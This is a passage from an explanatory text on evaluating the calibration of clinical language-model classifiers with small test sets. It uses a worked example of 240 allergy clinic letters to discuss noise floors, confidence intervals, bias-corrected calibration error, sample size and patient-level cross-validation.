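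Their own measure, $\text{ECE}_{\text{ML}}$, treats each label separately. It divides the cases into those where the model predicts the label, with a probability of at least 0.5, and those where it doesn't. It then splits each side into up to five equal-size groups of at least five cases and takes the plain average of the gaps, so a group with few cases counts as much as one with many. For the clinic's three groups, a plain average would be 0.143 instead of 0.0875, because the 25-point error on the ten most confident letters counts for more. Unlike the two previous measures, this one would be zero for a calibrated model, apart from gaps due to chance. But it can also be misleadingly low. On MIMIC-III, many labels with between 10 and 100 training examples had errors near zero, some of them only because the model never predicted them.

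On RCV1, the measure also added to the evidence against rebalancing. BERT's error was 7.8 percentage points with ordinary training, 9.4 with oversampling, and 14.8 when training gave more weight to positive cases of rarer labels. Focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence, lowered the error to 5.4 and slightly improved classification.

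For safety reasons, a user may act on a threshold other than 0.5, and Henning and colleagues suggest that the predictions can then be split at that threshold. The clinic would split its letters at 0.10. For the 50 letters below the threshold, its model predicts 2.5 reactions and there are 4. For the 30 above it, the model predicts 17.5 and there are 12. These two comparisons are easy to explain to clinicians, and they correspond to the letters that will be filed and the letters that will be reviewed.

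### Good calibration for the wrong reasons

None of these measures shows which features of a letter a probability depends on. Suppose 70% of letters from the clinic's allergy department report reactions, and the model gives every letter from the department a probability of 0.70 because it has learned to recognise the letterhead. The model is well calibrated for these letters, even though it uses nothing they say about symptoms or drugs. Once the department changes its letterhead, or starts sending routine follow-up letters on the same paper, the probabilities will be wrong.

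Such shortcuts are common in language models, and in tests on several classification tasks, models that seemed well calibrated often relied on them more. The clinic can check for them by removing headers, signatures and department names from the test letters and measuring calibration again. If the probabilities change a great deal, the original ECE depended partly on these details and may not hold if the clinic changes them.

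### What to report

Reporting guidelines already require most of what a reader needs. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) calls for studies of medical prediction models to report at least discrimination and calibration, including a calibration plot, with confidence intervals for every estimate. It also recommends smooth calibration curves and the distribution of predicted values. Studies that rebalanced their classes should explain why and describe any later recalibration. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends this checklist to language models and emphasizes task-specific performance measures. When the output is a probability that clinicians will act on, those measures have to include calibration.

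A sufficient report on the 80 test letters would give the number of positives (16) and the AUROC (0.78), then show a calibration plot with a smoothed curve and, beneath it, the distributions of predictions for positive and negative letters. It would summarise the plot with the O/E ratio (0.8) and the calibration slope (0.56). It would compare the Brier score of 0.133 with the 0.16 from predicting 20% for every letter, and the net benefit of 0.125 at the clinic's threshold with the 0.111 from reviewing every letter. All the estimates need confidence intervals, which will be wide because the test set is so small.

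Collins and colleagues also ask how a study calculated its predictions. For a prompted model, the clinic would report the exact model version and prompt, and whether the probability came from answer tokens, a stated percentage or repeated samples. ECE is optional, but it helps readers compare the results with other studies if the clinic states whether it used the probability of a reaction or of the chosen answer, and how it grouped the letters.

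## How much a small test set can show

The clinic's ECE of 0.0875 comes from 80 letters, only 16 of them positive. Another 80 letters from the same clinic would give a different ECE, and even a perfectly calibrated model would almost never have an ECE of exactly zero. Before acting on a measured ECE, the clinic needs to know how large an ECE would arise by chance alone and how far the true frequencies could be from the observed ones.

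### The noise floor

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of eight letters a probability of 0.20. The expected number of positives is 1.6, but the actual number must be whole, so the observed frequency is a multiple of one eighth, such as 0.125 or 0.25, and can never equal 0.20. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so gaps in different groups add up instead of cancelling out. The noise floor is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show on test sets of a given size.

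It follows from the binomial distribution. In a group of $m$ letters that all have a true probability $p$, the observed frequency has a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. If $m$ is large enough, the distribution is close to normal, and a normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations from its mean. The average gap in the group is therefore about

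$$0.80\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With $n$ letters in $B$ groups of equal size, each group has $m = n/B$ letters and a weight of $1/B$ in the ECE. Adding up the weighted gaps gives

$$\text{noise floor} \approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}\;\times\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

The last factor is the mean of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the groups. It can't exceed 0.5, and it would be 0.40 if every letter had a probability of 0.20. A model that separates the letters to some extent has a lower value, and 0.35 is plausible for the clinic's task. With ten groups, the noise floor is then:

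| Test letters | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.10 |
| 240 | 0.057 |
| 2,400 | 0.018 |

If the clinic had used the usual ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model would have shown a calibration error of about 0.10 on its 80 letters by chance. Halving this chance error takes four times as many letters, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 7,800. Using fewer groups also reduces it, but lets more real errors cancel out within each group.

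The formula helps in interpreting published results. Sinha and colleagues had 104 test records in their smoking task, so with ten groups the noise floor was at most 0.12, even if all the probabilities were near 0.5. BERT's average ECE of 0.296 on that task is far too large to be due to chance, but an ECE of 0.10 would have been weak evidence of miscalibration.

The normal approximation is inaccurate when the expected number of positives or negatives in a group is below about one. Eight letters with a predicted probability of 0.01 have an expected total of 0.08 positives. The formula gives an average gap of 0.028 for them, but the exact binomial value is 0.018. For ten letters at 0.95, the formula gives 0.055, which is below the exact value of 0.060. Probabilities near 0 and 1 are common in clinical text classification, so it is safer to calculate the floor exactly or by simulation. The formula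 also assumes that the letters are independent. The clinic's 240 letters come from only 160 patients, and two letters about the same patient will often describe the same reaction, so the true floor is somewhat higher.

The clinic's three groups differ in size, so the gaps have to be added up group by group:

$$\frac{0.80}{80}\left(\sqrt{50(0.05)(0.95)} + \sqrt{20(0.40)(0.60)} + \sqrt{10(0.95)(0.05)}\right) \approx 0.044.$$

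The exact value is 0.045. Chance alone would therefore produce an ECE about half as large as the one the clinic measured.

### Intervals for the clinic's results

Looking at the groups separately is more informative. Each observed frequency is a proportion, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well in small samples. For an observed frequency $o$ among $m$ letters, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

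$$\frac{o + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}.$$

| Group | Predicted probability | Positives | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 4 of 50 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| High | 0.95 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.89 |

The high group has only ten letters, yet its interval excludes the predicted 0.95. A direct calculation agrees. If each of ten letters really had a 95% chance of reporting a reaction, the probability of finding seven or fewer positives would be

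$$\sum_{j=0}^{7}\binom{10}{j}\,0.95^{\,j}\,0.05^{\,10-j} \approx 0.012.$$

The clinic would have noticed a large gap in any of the three groups, so the probability of seeing one this large by chance is up to three times as high, or 0.035. That is still fairly strong evidence. A small test set can reveal gross overconfidence because a model that assigns 95% probability to its answers should be wrong about one time in twenty, and three errors in ten are unlikely to be due to chance. But ten letters are too few to estimate precisely what the probability should have been, since any value from 0.40 to 0.89 is compatible with the data.

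The low group matters more for the clinic's decision, but the data are much less conclusive there. Its interval contains the predicted 0.05, the main threshold of 0.10 and the alternative threshold of 0.0625, so the clinic can't tell from these 50 letters whether to file such letters or review them. At the 0.10 threshold, one more letter reporting a reaction would have eliminated the model's advantage over reviewing everything. The whole interval would have been below 0.10 only if none of the 50 letters had reported a reaction.

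For the O/E ratio, analysts usually calculate the interval on the logarithmic scale, because a ratio can't fall below zero. With $O$ observed positives and an overall frequency of $o$, the standard error of $\ln(\text{O/E})$ is about $\sqrt{(1-o)/O}$, and the 95% interval is

$$\text{O/E}\times\exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-o}{O}}\right) = 0.8 \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{16}}\right),$$

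or about 0.52 to 1.24. At the lower end, the model predicts nearly twice as many reactions as there are. At the upper end, there are a quarter more reactions than it predicts. The clinic's test set therefore doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low on average.

The calibration slope is 0.56, with an interval of about 0.27 to 0.84 based on the standard error from the logistic regression. The interval excludes 1, so the evidence that the probabilities are too extreme is stronger than the evidence that they are too high. However, this evidence comes largely from a few confident mistakes, and a standard error based on so few cases is only approximate.

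### Conclusions from 45 documents

Published studies have drawn conclusions from groups as small as the clinic's. Ferrell, Raskin and Zimmerman (2023), in *Calibrating a Transformer-Based Model’s Confidence on Community-Engaged Research Studies*, tested three fine-tuned language models on 45 research protocols from a university's ethics board. Reviewers had sorted the protocols by how closely the researchers worked with a community partner. Thirteen had no partner, 13 had a limited partnership and 19 had a closer one.

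BERT classified 29 protocols correctly, and Bio+Clinical BERT and XLM-RoBERTa classified 24 each. All three recognised only 3 of the 13 limited partnerships. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.50 for that proportion, so the models may recognise as few as one such protocol in twelve or as many as one in two.

Ferrell and colleagues then compared the models' recalibrated confidence on right and wrong answers. For the closer partnerships, BERT's confidence averaged 66% when it was right and 87% when it was wrong. But BERT got only three of those 19 protocols wrong, so the 87% is an average of three widely varying numbers. Across all 45 protocols, its confidence averaged 65% on right answers and 62% on wrong ones. Ferrell and colleagues concluded that BERT's scores would mislead a human reviewer and that calibrated confidence can be a misleading guide to a model's competence.

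The figures from Ferrell and colleagues support a different reading, that BERT was almost perfectly calibrated on average but couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average confidence over all 45 protocols works out at 64.1%, and its accuracy was 64.4%. The other two models separated right from wrong answers better but were overconfident by about eight percentage points. With 45 documents, the standard error of an accuracy is about seven percentage points, so chance could easily account for that gap too. The paper calls for larger samples.

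### Why the measured error is too high

Chance inflates ECE most when a model is well calibrated. If the true gap in a group is zero, a chance deviation in either direction adds to the error. If the true gap is 25 points, chance makes the observed gap larger about as often as it makes it smaller, so the deviations nearly average out.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They chose a distribution of predictions and a true calibration curve, which determined the true error. They then generated many test sets and compared the average measured error with the true error. To keep the simulations realistic, they fitted the distributions and curves to ten trained image classifiers.

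In one simulation, Roelofs and colleagues tested a perfectly calibrated model on a million test sets of 200 cases each, sorting the predictions into 15 equal-width groups. The measured error was consistently well above zero. With 200 cases, an average measured error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the predictions were distributed. Even with 5,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could appear to be off by two percentage points. Roelofs and colleagues used a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary ECE does, so their percentages don't apply exactly to the clinic's measure.

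Equal-size groups gave less bias than equal-width groups for every group-based estimator tested. The classifiers were confident about most images, so equal-width grouping put nearly everything in the top group and left a few cases in each of the others, where the observed frequencies were mostly noise.

One way to reduce the bias is to use the data to limit the number of groups. Roelofs and colleagues start with two equal-size groups and add more as long as the observed frequency rises from each group to the next. When the frequency first falls between groups, they go back to the previous number of groups. They reason that a sensible model's higher predictions should correspond to higher true frequencies, so a dip is probably noise. They call the resulting measure the monotonic sweep calibration error.

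Another is to estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed an estimator of this kind from weather forecasting. It works on squared gaps:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left[(\bar p_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{o_k(1-o_k)}{n_k - 1}\right].$$

The subtracted term estimates the variance of the group's observed frequency, which is how much chance adds to the squared gap on average. For the clinic, the squared gaps average 0.0140 and the correction is 0.0063, leaving 0.0077. Taking square roots gives an error of 0.118 before the correction and 0.088 after it. (The corrected error is close to the clinic's ECE only by coincidence, because the two measures average the gaps differently.) Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for a reasonable estimate grows with the square root of the number of groups with the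 correction, and with the number of groups itself without it.

Ordinary ECE has no equally simple formula. Kumar and colleagues suggest a heuristic that treats the observed frequencies as the true ones and simulates new frequencies around them. The amount by which the average simulated ECE exceeds the measured ECE is then subtracted from the measured ECE. For the clinic, the simulated average is 0.095, which is 0.008 above the measured value, so the corrected ECE is about 0.080.

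This correction of 0.008 is much smaller than the noise floor of 0.044. Subtracting the whole floor would be a mistake, because the floor applies to a model with no real gaps. But 0.008 is probably too little, because the heuristic treats all the observed gaps as real. The right correction depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which the clinic doesn't yet know.

Which estimator is better depends on how well calibrated the classifier already is. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the sweep had less bias on realistic, miscalibrated classifiers, and the subtraction method had less on perfectly calibrated ones. Both were better than the standard equal-width ECE. When they used each measure to pick the best of three recalibration methods for ten networks, the sweep agreed with a more careful reference estimate for seven networks, and the standard ECE for only three. But the variance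 hardly depended on the estimator, so switching to a less biased one would do little to reduce the random error in an estimate from 80 letters.

Grouping also biases the estimated calibration error downward, because real errors can cancel within a group. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 photographs. With 15 groups, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but with more groups it was at least twice that. They could use more groups because they had so many photographs. In a small test set, more groups would uncover real errors but also add false ones.

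Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, explain both biases by showing that ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test data, with one free value per group. With too few groups, the curve misses the true shape, and with too many it follows the noise. They therefore choose the number of groups by cross-validation within the test set, keeping the number whose curve best predicts the outcomes of held-out letters. With only 16 positives, each fold would contain just a few, so the clinic would probably do better to fix two or three groups before looking at the results.

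### Testing against simulated outcomes

A clinic that wants to know whether its model's ECE could be pure chance can find out by simulation, without any formula:

1. Keep the model's 80 probabilities as they are.
2. Draw an artificial outcome for every letter, so that a letter at 0.40 becomes positive with a probability of 0.40.
3. Calculate the ECE from the artificial outcomes, with the same grouping as before.
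4. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one.

The model is perfectly calibrated for the artificial outcomes by construction, so the simulated ECE values are due to chance alone. Their average is the noise floor. With only three groups, the clinic can do an exact calculation instead of a simulation. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.0875 or more in 5.4% of test sets. By the usual 5% standard, the clinic narrowly fails to reject the hypothesis that its model is calibrated.

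The model may still be miscalibrated. With these groups, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the ECE is at least 0.10. Suppose the true frequencies equal the observed ones, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70, so the model is overconfident. A new set of 80 letters would then have an ECE of 0.10 or more only 49% of the time, so the test would miss this overconfidence in about half of such sets.

Roelofs and colleagues found similar limits in their own simulated test, again with a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 cases, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases.

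The result also depends on what the test measures. ECE gives little weight to the ten letters in the high group, although they provide the clearest evidence of a problem. The clinic could count confident errors instead. Its model is 95% sure of its answer for 60 letters, in the low and high groups together, and should get about three wrong. It gets seven wrong. A calibrated model would get at least seven wrong only 3% of the time, so by this measure the clinic would reject calibration at the 5% level. But it has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because anyone who tries several and reports the most striking will find "significant" miscalibration too often.

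A confidence interval for the calibration error is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, but the bootstrap, the most popular way to get one, is unreliable on small test sets. It draws new test sets at random, with replacement, from the cases in the real one, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. The new sets inherit every chance gap in the original and add more, so the bootstrap counts noise as miscalibration. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated sets of 100 cases in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. When the true error was small, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time.

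Sun and colleagues derived an interval that allows for the different behaviour of calibrated and miscalibrated models, and its coverage was about right even with 100 cases. A model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other patient data had a corrected root-mean-square error of 4.5%. The bootstrap gave an interval of 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated, but Sun and colleagues' method gave 0 to 8.3%. Because the second interval reaches zero, the test data can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one, or from one with an error of 8%.

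### How many cases a calibration study needs

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how unstable calibration curves are in small samples. They took a model that predicts whether a patient in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate and assumed that its probabilities were exactly right. They then simulated the outcomes of 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, drew the calibration curve, and repeated this 100 times. Every curve should have followed the diagonal, but where the model predicted a risk below 0.05, the curves ranged from about 0 to 0.3, and at a predicted 0.9 they ranged from about 0.6 to 1. A research team with a single sample of 100 patients would see only one of these curves and might well report that a good model was miscalibrated.

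To avoid this, researchers have often used rules of thumb, such as having at least 100 events (positive cases) and 100 non-events to estimate AUROC and the calibration slope, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. The clinic has 48 positive letters in its whole dataset, 16 of them in the test set.

Even these numbers can be too small. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated tests of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that 22% of the patients had, again assuming that the model was perfectly calibrated.

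| | About 100 events (461 patients) | About 200 events (922 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the slope's 95% interval | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Average width of the O/E interval | 0.35 | 0.25 |

With 100 events, a typical interval for the slope would run from about 0.77 to 1.23. Models with clearly overconfident or clearly underconfident probabilities could both produce slopes in that range. To narrow the interval to a width of 0.2, Snell and colleagues needed 2,430 patients, including 531 events.

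The number of events can't settle the matter alone, because the spread of the predictions also affects precision. For a calibrated model, the standard error of the slope is approximately

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(x_i - \bar x)^2}},$$

where $x_i$ is the logit of case $i$ and $\bar x$ is the mean logit, weighted by $p_i(1-p_i)$. If all the predictions are close together, the squared distances are small and the standard error is large, just as it is hard to judge the slope of a line from points that nearly coincide. When the logits in Snell and colleagues' simulations had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the slope's interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

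Riley and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting. The researcher specifies the expected share of positives, the expected AUROC and the distribution of the model's predictions, usually taken from the study that developed the model. Assuming good calibration is sensible because it gives the larger sample size. The researcher then decides how narrow each interval should be, calculates the number of cases needed for each measure and uses the largest number. If no formula fits, the researcher can simulate test sets of increasing size until the average interval is narrow enough.

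For the covid-19 model, they assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate and that the AUROC would be 0.77. The calculation gave these minimum numbers:

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients (events) |
|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.22 | 423 (182) |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 (408) |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 (149) |
| Standardised net benefit at a threshold of 0.3 | 0.2 | 407 (175) |

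The study would need 949 patients, because the slope is the hardest of the four to estimate. To check that this was enough, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 calibration curves at that size. In most regions the curves were within 0.05 to 0.15 of one another. The spread was 0.15 to 0.20 with 466 patients, which satisfies the 200-event rule, and 0.20 to 0.25 with 233. Narrowing the slope's interval from 0.3 to 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients and reduced the spread only slightly, to between 0.05 and 0.10, so they judged 949 a sensible target.

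The clinic can do the same calculation for a hypothetical calibrated model that gives the three groups probabilities of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70. On 80 letters, the slope's interval would be about 1.03 wide, so a perfect slope of 1 would typically have an interval from about 0.5 to 1.5. Reducing the width to 0.3 would take about 940 test letters (about 190 of them positive), nearly four times as many as the clinic has altogether.

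Riley and colleagues add that a calibration curve should at least be precise around the thresholds that matter for decisions. This requirement is harder for the clinic to meet. If 8% of letters in the low group really report a reaction, the clinic would need about 700 letters from that group, or about 1,100 test letters in all, to show that the rate is below the 10% threshold.

For a dataset of fixed size, Riley and colleagues suggest reversing the calculation to see in advance how precise the results can be. If the clinic tested its method on all 240 letters, as cross-validation would allow, the expected width of the slope's interval would fall from 1.03 to about 0.59.

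## Dividing scarce data for training and testing

The clinic can't use the same letter to both train and test a model. It can divide its 240 letters once and test a single model, or divide them repeatedly and combine the results of several models. Dividing them repeatedly makes better use of the letters, but the combined results don't describe any one model.

### A single held-out set

The clinic's original plan, which is the simplest, is to train one model on 160 letters, test it on the other 80 and put that same model into use. This takes one training run, and the test results apply directly to the model clinicians will see.

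The drawback is that the test set contains only 16 positive letters. At the 0.10 threshold the model caught 12 of them, a sensitivity of 0.75 with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.51 to 0.90. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, found that testing a good but imperfect classifier usually takes 75 to 100 cases. Sensitivity depends only on the positive cases, so the clinic has about a fifth of the 75 it would need.

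With a single split, the clinic also can't measure how much the model depends on which letters it was trained on and on the random seed. If the clinic retrains on all 240 letters after the test, as many teams do, the test results will be for the earlier model rather than the one it uses.

### Cross-validation

In five-fold cross-validation, the clinic divides its letters into five folds of 48. It trains a model on four folds (192 letters), tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. Every letter gets one probability from a model that was not trained on it. This takes five training runs and uses all 48 positives for testing. If the sensitivity were again 0.75, its interval would narrow to 0.61–0.85, treating the predictions as independent.

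The clinic would then train a sixth model on all 240 letters and use that one. Beleites and colleagues call the five tested models surrogates. Applying the surrogates' results to the final model assumes that another 48 training letters make no difference. The extra letters probably help a little, so cross-validation tends to slightly underestimate the final model's performance.

Using more folds makes the surrogates more like the final model. Leave-one-out uses the most folds, training 240 models on 239 letters each, but *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes a flaw in it. Removing a positive letter leaves 47 positives among 239 (19.7%), and removing a negative one leaves 48 (20.1%). A useless model that always predicts the average of its training labels would therefore give every positive letter a slightly lower probability than every negative one.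 Its AUROC would be 0 instead of 0.5. With five folds that each contain 9 or 10 positives, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.48.

Even with well-balanced folds, cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of models trained on many datasets of the same kind than the final model's own error. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved this for ordinary linear regression. When the number of cases and the number of predictors grew together, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the final model's error fell to zero. A good result therefore suggests that the method usually works with about 200 letters, but it doesn't show whether this clinic's model is better or worse than usual. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuned language models, although there is no obvious reason why they should behave better.

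Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, argues that the right target is average performance across models trained on different samples, because developers keep adding data and retraining, and a result that holds for only one trained model soon goes out of date. The argument is good when a clinic plans to retrain every few months, but a clinic that intends to keep one model for years has more reason to test that model directly on new letters.

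### Error bars that are too narrow

Analysts often report the mean of the five fold results, with their spread as a margin of error. Varoquaux (2017) showed in *Cross-validation failure* that this can understate the error in brain-imaging studies, which had a median of 89 cases. From experiments and simulations, he estimated the margin within which 90% of cross-validated accuracies fall: ±15 percentage points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. For 240 letters, this suggests about ±7. Margins calculated from the spread across folds were at least 30% too narrow.

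The folds agree too well because they are not separate experiments. Any two of the clinic's five training sets share 144 of their 192 letters, and each letter that tests one model helps to train the other four. Let $a_1$ be the variance of the error on a single letter, $a_2$ the covariance between errors on two letters in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance between errors on letters in different folds. The variance of the average error over 240 letters is then

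$$\frac{1}{240}\,a_1 + \frac{47}{240}\,a_2 + \frac{192}{240}\,a_3.$$

The usual standard error includes only the first term. But if $a_3$ were just 0.5% of $a_1$, it would almost double the variance. The clinic can't reliably estimate $a_2$ and $a_3$ from its results. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every kind of data.

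In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, the usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. To correct this, they run the whole cross-validation many times on resampled parts of the data and estimate the variance from the results. They call this method nested cross-validation, though the name more often means the procedure for choosing settings described below. Each run requires many model fits (*Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, 2026).

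### Keeping each patient's letters together

The clinic's 240 letters come from 160 patients. Suppose 80 patients have one letter each and 80 have two. If the clinic assigns letters to folds at random, a patient's two letters have an 80% chance of landing in different folds. For about 129 of the 240 letters, the model being tested would then have trained on the same patient's other letter.

When letters about the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, information about the test cases reaches the model during training, which is a form of leakage. A follow-up letter often repeats the history from the previous one, sometimes word for word. If the model has learned that a letter about a patient with a rare skin disease and a rash after amoxicillin was positive, it can give the follow-up letter a probability of 0.97 and be right. For new patients, it may give the same probability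 and be right only 70% of the time. Testing on the follow-up letters would hide this overconfidence. Removing names doesn't prevent the leakage, because the shared history is enough to identify the patient.

The effect can be large, as Beleites and colleagues found when they classified about 2,550 light-scattering measurements of single cells into five types. When they divided the measurements at random, the classifier recognised 91% of the cells from one breast cancer line. When they kept all measurements from the same patient or laboratory batch together, it recognised only 31%, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing. For red blood cells, which are easy to recognise, the figure fell only from 99% to 97%. Leakage would probably matter most for letters in which the reaction is hard to recognise, which are also the letters for which the clinic most needs accurate probabilities.

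To keep each patient's letters in the same fold, the clinic divides patients instead of letters. It assigns 32 patients to each fold, choosing them so that every fold has about 48 letters and 9 or 10 positives. A single held-out set should also be split by patient, and labelled examples in a prompt should come from patients other than the one the new letter is about. Otherwise, if the clinic picks the examples most similar to the new letter, the closest match will often be another letter about the same patient.

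The exception is when the clinic will mainly use the model on follow-up letters about patients already in the training data. The clinic should then put each patient's earlier letters in the training set and the later ones in the test set, so that the test matches how the model will be used.

### Averaging ECE or pooling predictions

After five-fold cross-validation, the clinic can calculate an ECE for each fold and average the five values, or pool all 240 predictions and calculate one ECE. For the Brier score and log loss, which are averages over letters, both methods give the same result when the folds are of equal size. When the folds differ in size, the two methods can give different accuracies. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with folds of 10 and 90 cases, in which a model is 90% accurate on the small fold and 80% accurate on the large one. The average of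 the folds is 85%, but the pooled accuracy is 81%.

Averaging ECE over folds and pooling the folds give different results even when the folds are equal, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap. By the noise-floor formula, a perfectly calibrated model tested on 48 letters in ten groups has an average ECE of about 0.13. Averaging over five such folds makes the result more stable but leaves it centred on 0.13, because chance pushes the ECE of every fold upward. Pooling combines the gaps before ECE discards their signs, so chance deviations in opposite directions cancel. With all 240 letters in ten groups, the floor falls to about 0.057.

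But real errors can cancel in the same way, because the pooled predictions come from five different models. Suppose two of the models each give ten letters a probability of 0.40. In one fold six of the letters are positive, and in the other two are. Both models are wrong by 20 points, but the pooled rate is 8 positives among 20 letters, which is exactly 0.40. Pooled ECE therefore describes a mixture of models that nobody will use. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), which also combines the signed gaps from all folds before taking absolute values, notes that its result doesn't prove that combining the corrections from separate folds into one gives a calibrated correction.

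The clinic can look for this kind of cancelling by comparing the expected and observed number of positives in each fold. This would reveal only large differences, because even a calibrated model's total can be off by four or five positives in 48 letters. Pooled ECE is still the better choice for 240 letters, since the floor of 0.13 on per-fold ECE would hide most errors the clinic cares about. The Brier score and log loss are useful alongside it because they avoid the cancelling. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* relied on log loss and squared error instead of calibration plots, and still found large differences between folds.

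Pooling, by contrast, can distort AUROC because it compares letters scored by different models. If one model's probabilities are generally higher than another's, the pooled ranking gets worse. Averaging the AUROCs from each fold avoids this, but each fold has only 9 or 10 positives, so each AUROC is imprecise. *Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) gives an extreme example from drug discovery, with three test folds of 30 to 35 compounds and between one and six compounds in the rarer class. The same method had AUROCs of 0.38, 0.97 and 0.68. Reporting only the average of 0.67 would hide the uncertainty in these results. The 95% interval for the first fold alone ran from 0.02 to 0.94.

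### Repeated cross-validation and the bootstrap

The result of cross-validation depends partly on how the letters happen to fall into folds. The clinic can reduce this dependence by repeating the whole procedure, say 20 times, with a new random division of the patients each time, which means training 100 models.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that repeated splitting helps more than standard theory suggests. The theory predicts only a small benefit, because five folds already test every letter once. They trained models on small parts of large public datasets and used the rest to measure the models' true performance. To match the precision of 20 random splits that each held out a fifth of the data, a single test set would have had to be about 4 to 11 times larger. The benefit was still growing after five splits in every experiment, including those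 that fine-tuned BERT and two other language models on customer reviews.

The gain can exceed 5, even though the clinic's whole dataset is only five times as large as one fold, because some errors are specific to one training run. Another model might get the same letter right, so testing many models on each letter averages those errors out. Retraining with new seeds on one fixed split also averages them out, but it can't correct for an unusual set of test letters.

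Repeated splitting can also reveal occasional training failures. In Eve and colleagues' tests, BERT had a slightly higher average score than XLM-RoBERTa because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed badly. A single split ranked the two correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 56% for 20 splits. A clinic that fine-tunes only once could get one of these failures, or could miss the fact that they occur.

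The clinic should calculate a pooled ECE for each repetition and average the 20 values. The repeats don't add any new letters, however, so the noise floor will still be about 0.057. If the clinic treated all 4,800 predictions as separate letters, the formula would give a floor of 0.013, and a perfectly calibrated model would look badly miscalibrated. The clinic also shouldn't average each letter's 20 probabilities first unless it plans to use an ensemble, because the result would describe an ensemble instead of a single model.

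The bootstrap is another way to repeat the test. The clinic draws 160 patients at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It trains a model on the drawn patients' letters and tests it on the other patients' letters. On average, the training set contains 152 different letters, some of them repeated, and 88 are left for testing. Repeating this 200 times requires training 200 models. The spread of the results reflects variation in both the training and the test letters, but the samples overlap too much for it to be an exact margin of error.

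This bootstrap differs from the one in the previous section, which resampled only the test cases of a finished model. With fine-tuning, it will probably make the clinic's method look worse calibrated than it is, because models trained on fewer distinct letters tend to be more overconfident. Beleites and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the bootstrap and repeated cross-validation had similar overall uncertainty, so the clinic has little reason to prefer the bootstrap.

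### Nested cross-validation

So far the clinic has trained every model with the same settings, such as the number of passes through the data or the strength of label smoothing. If it tries several settings and reports the best cross-validated result, that result will be too good, because it will be partly due to luck. Varoquaux demonstrated this with brain scans whose labels he had altered so that no method could really do better than 50%. He tried almost 50 common combinations of methods, and their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 scanning sessions, but the best reached 71% with only four.

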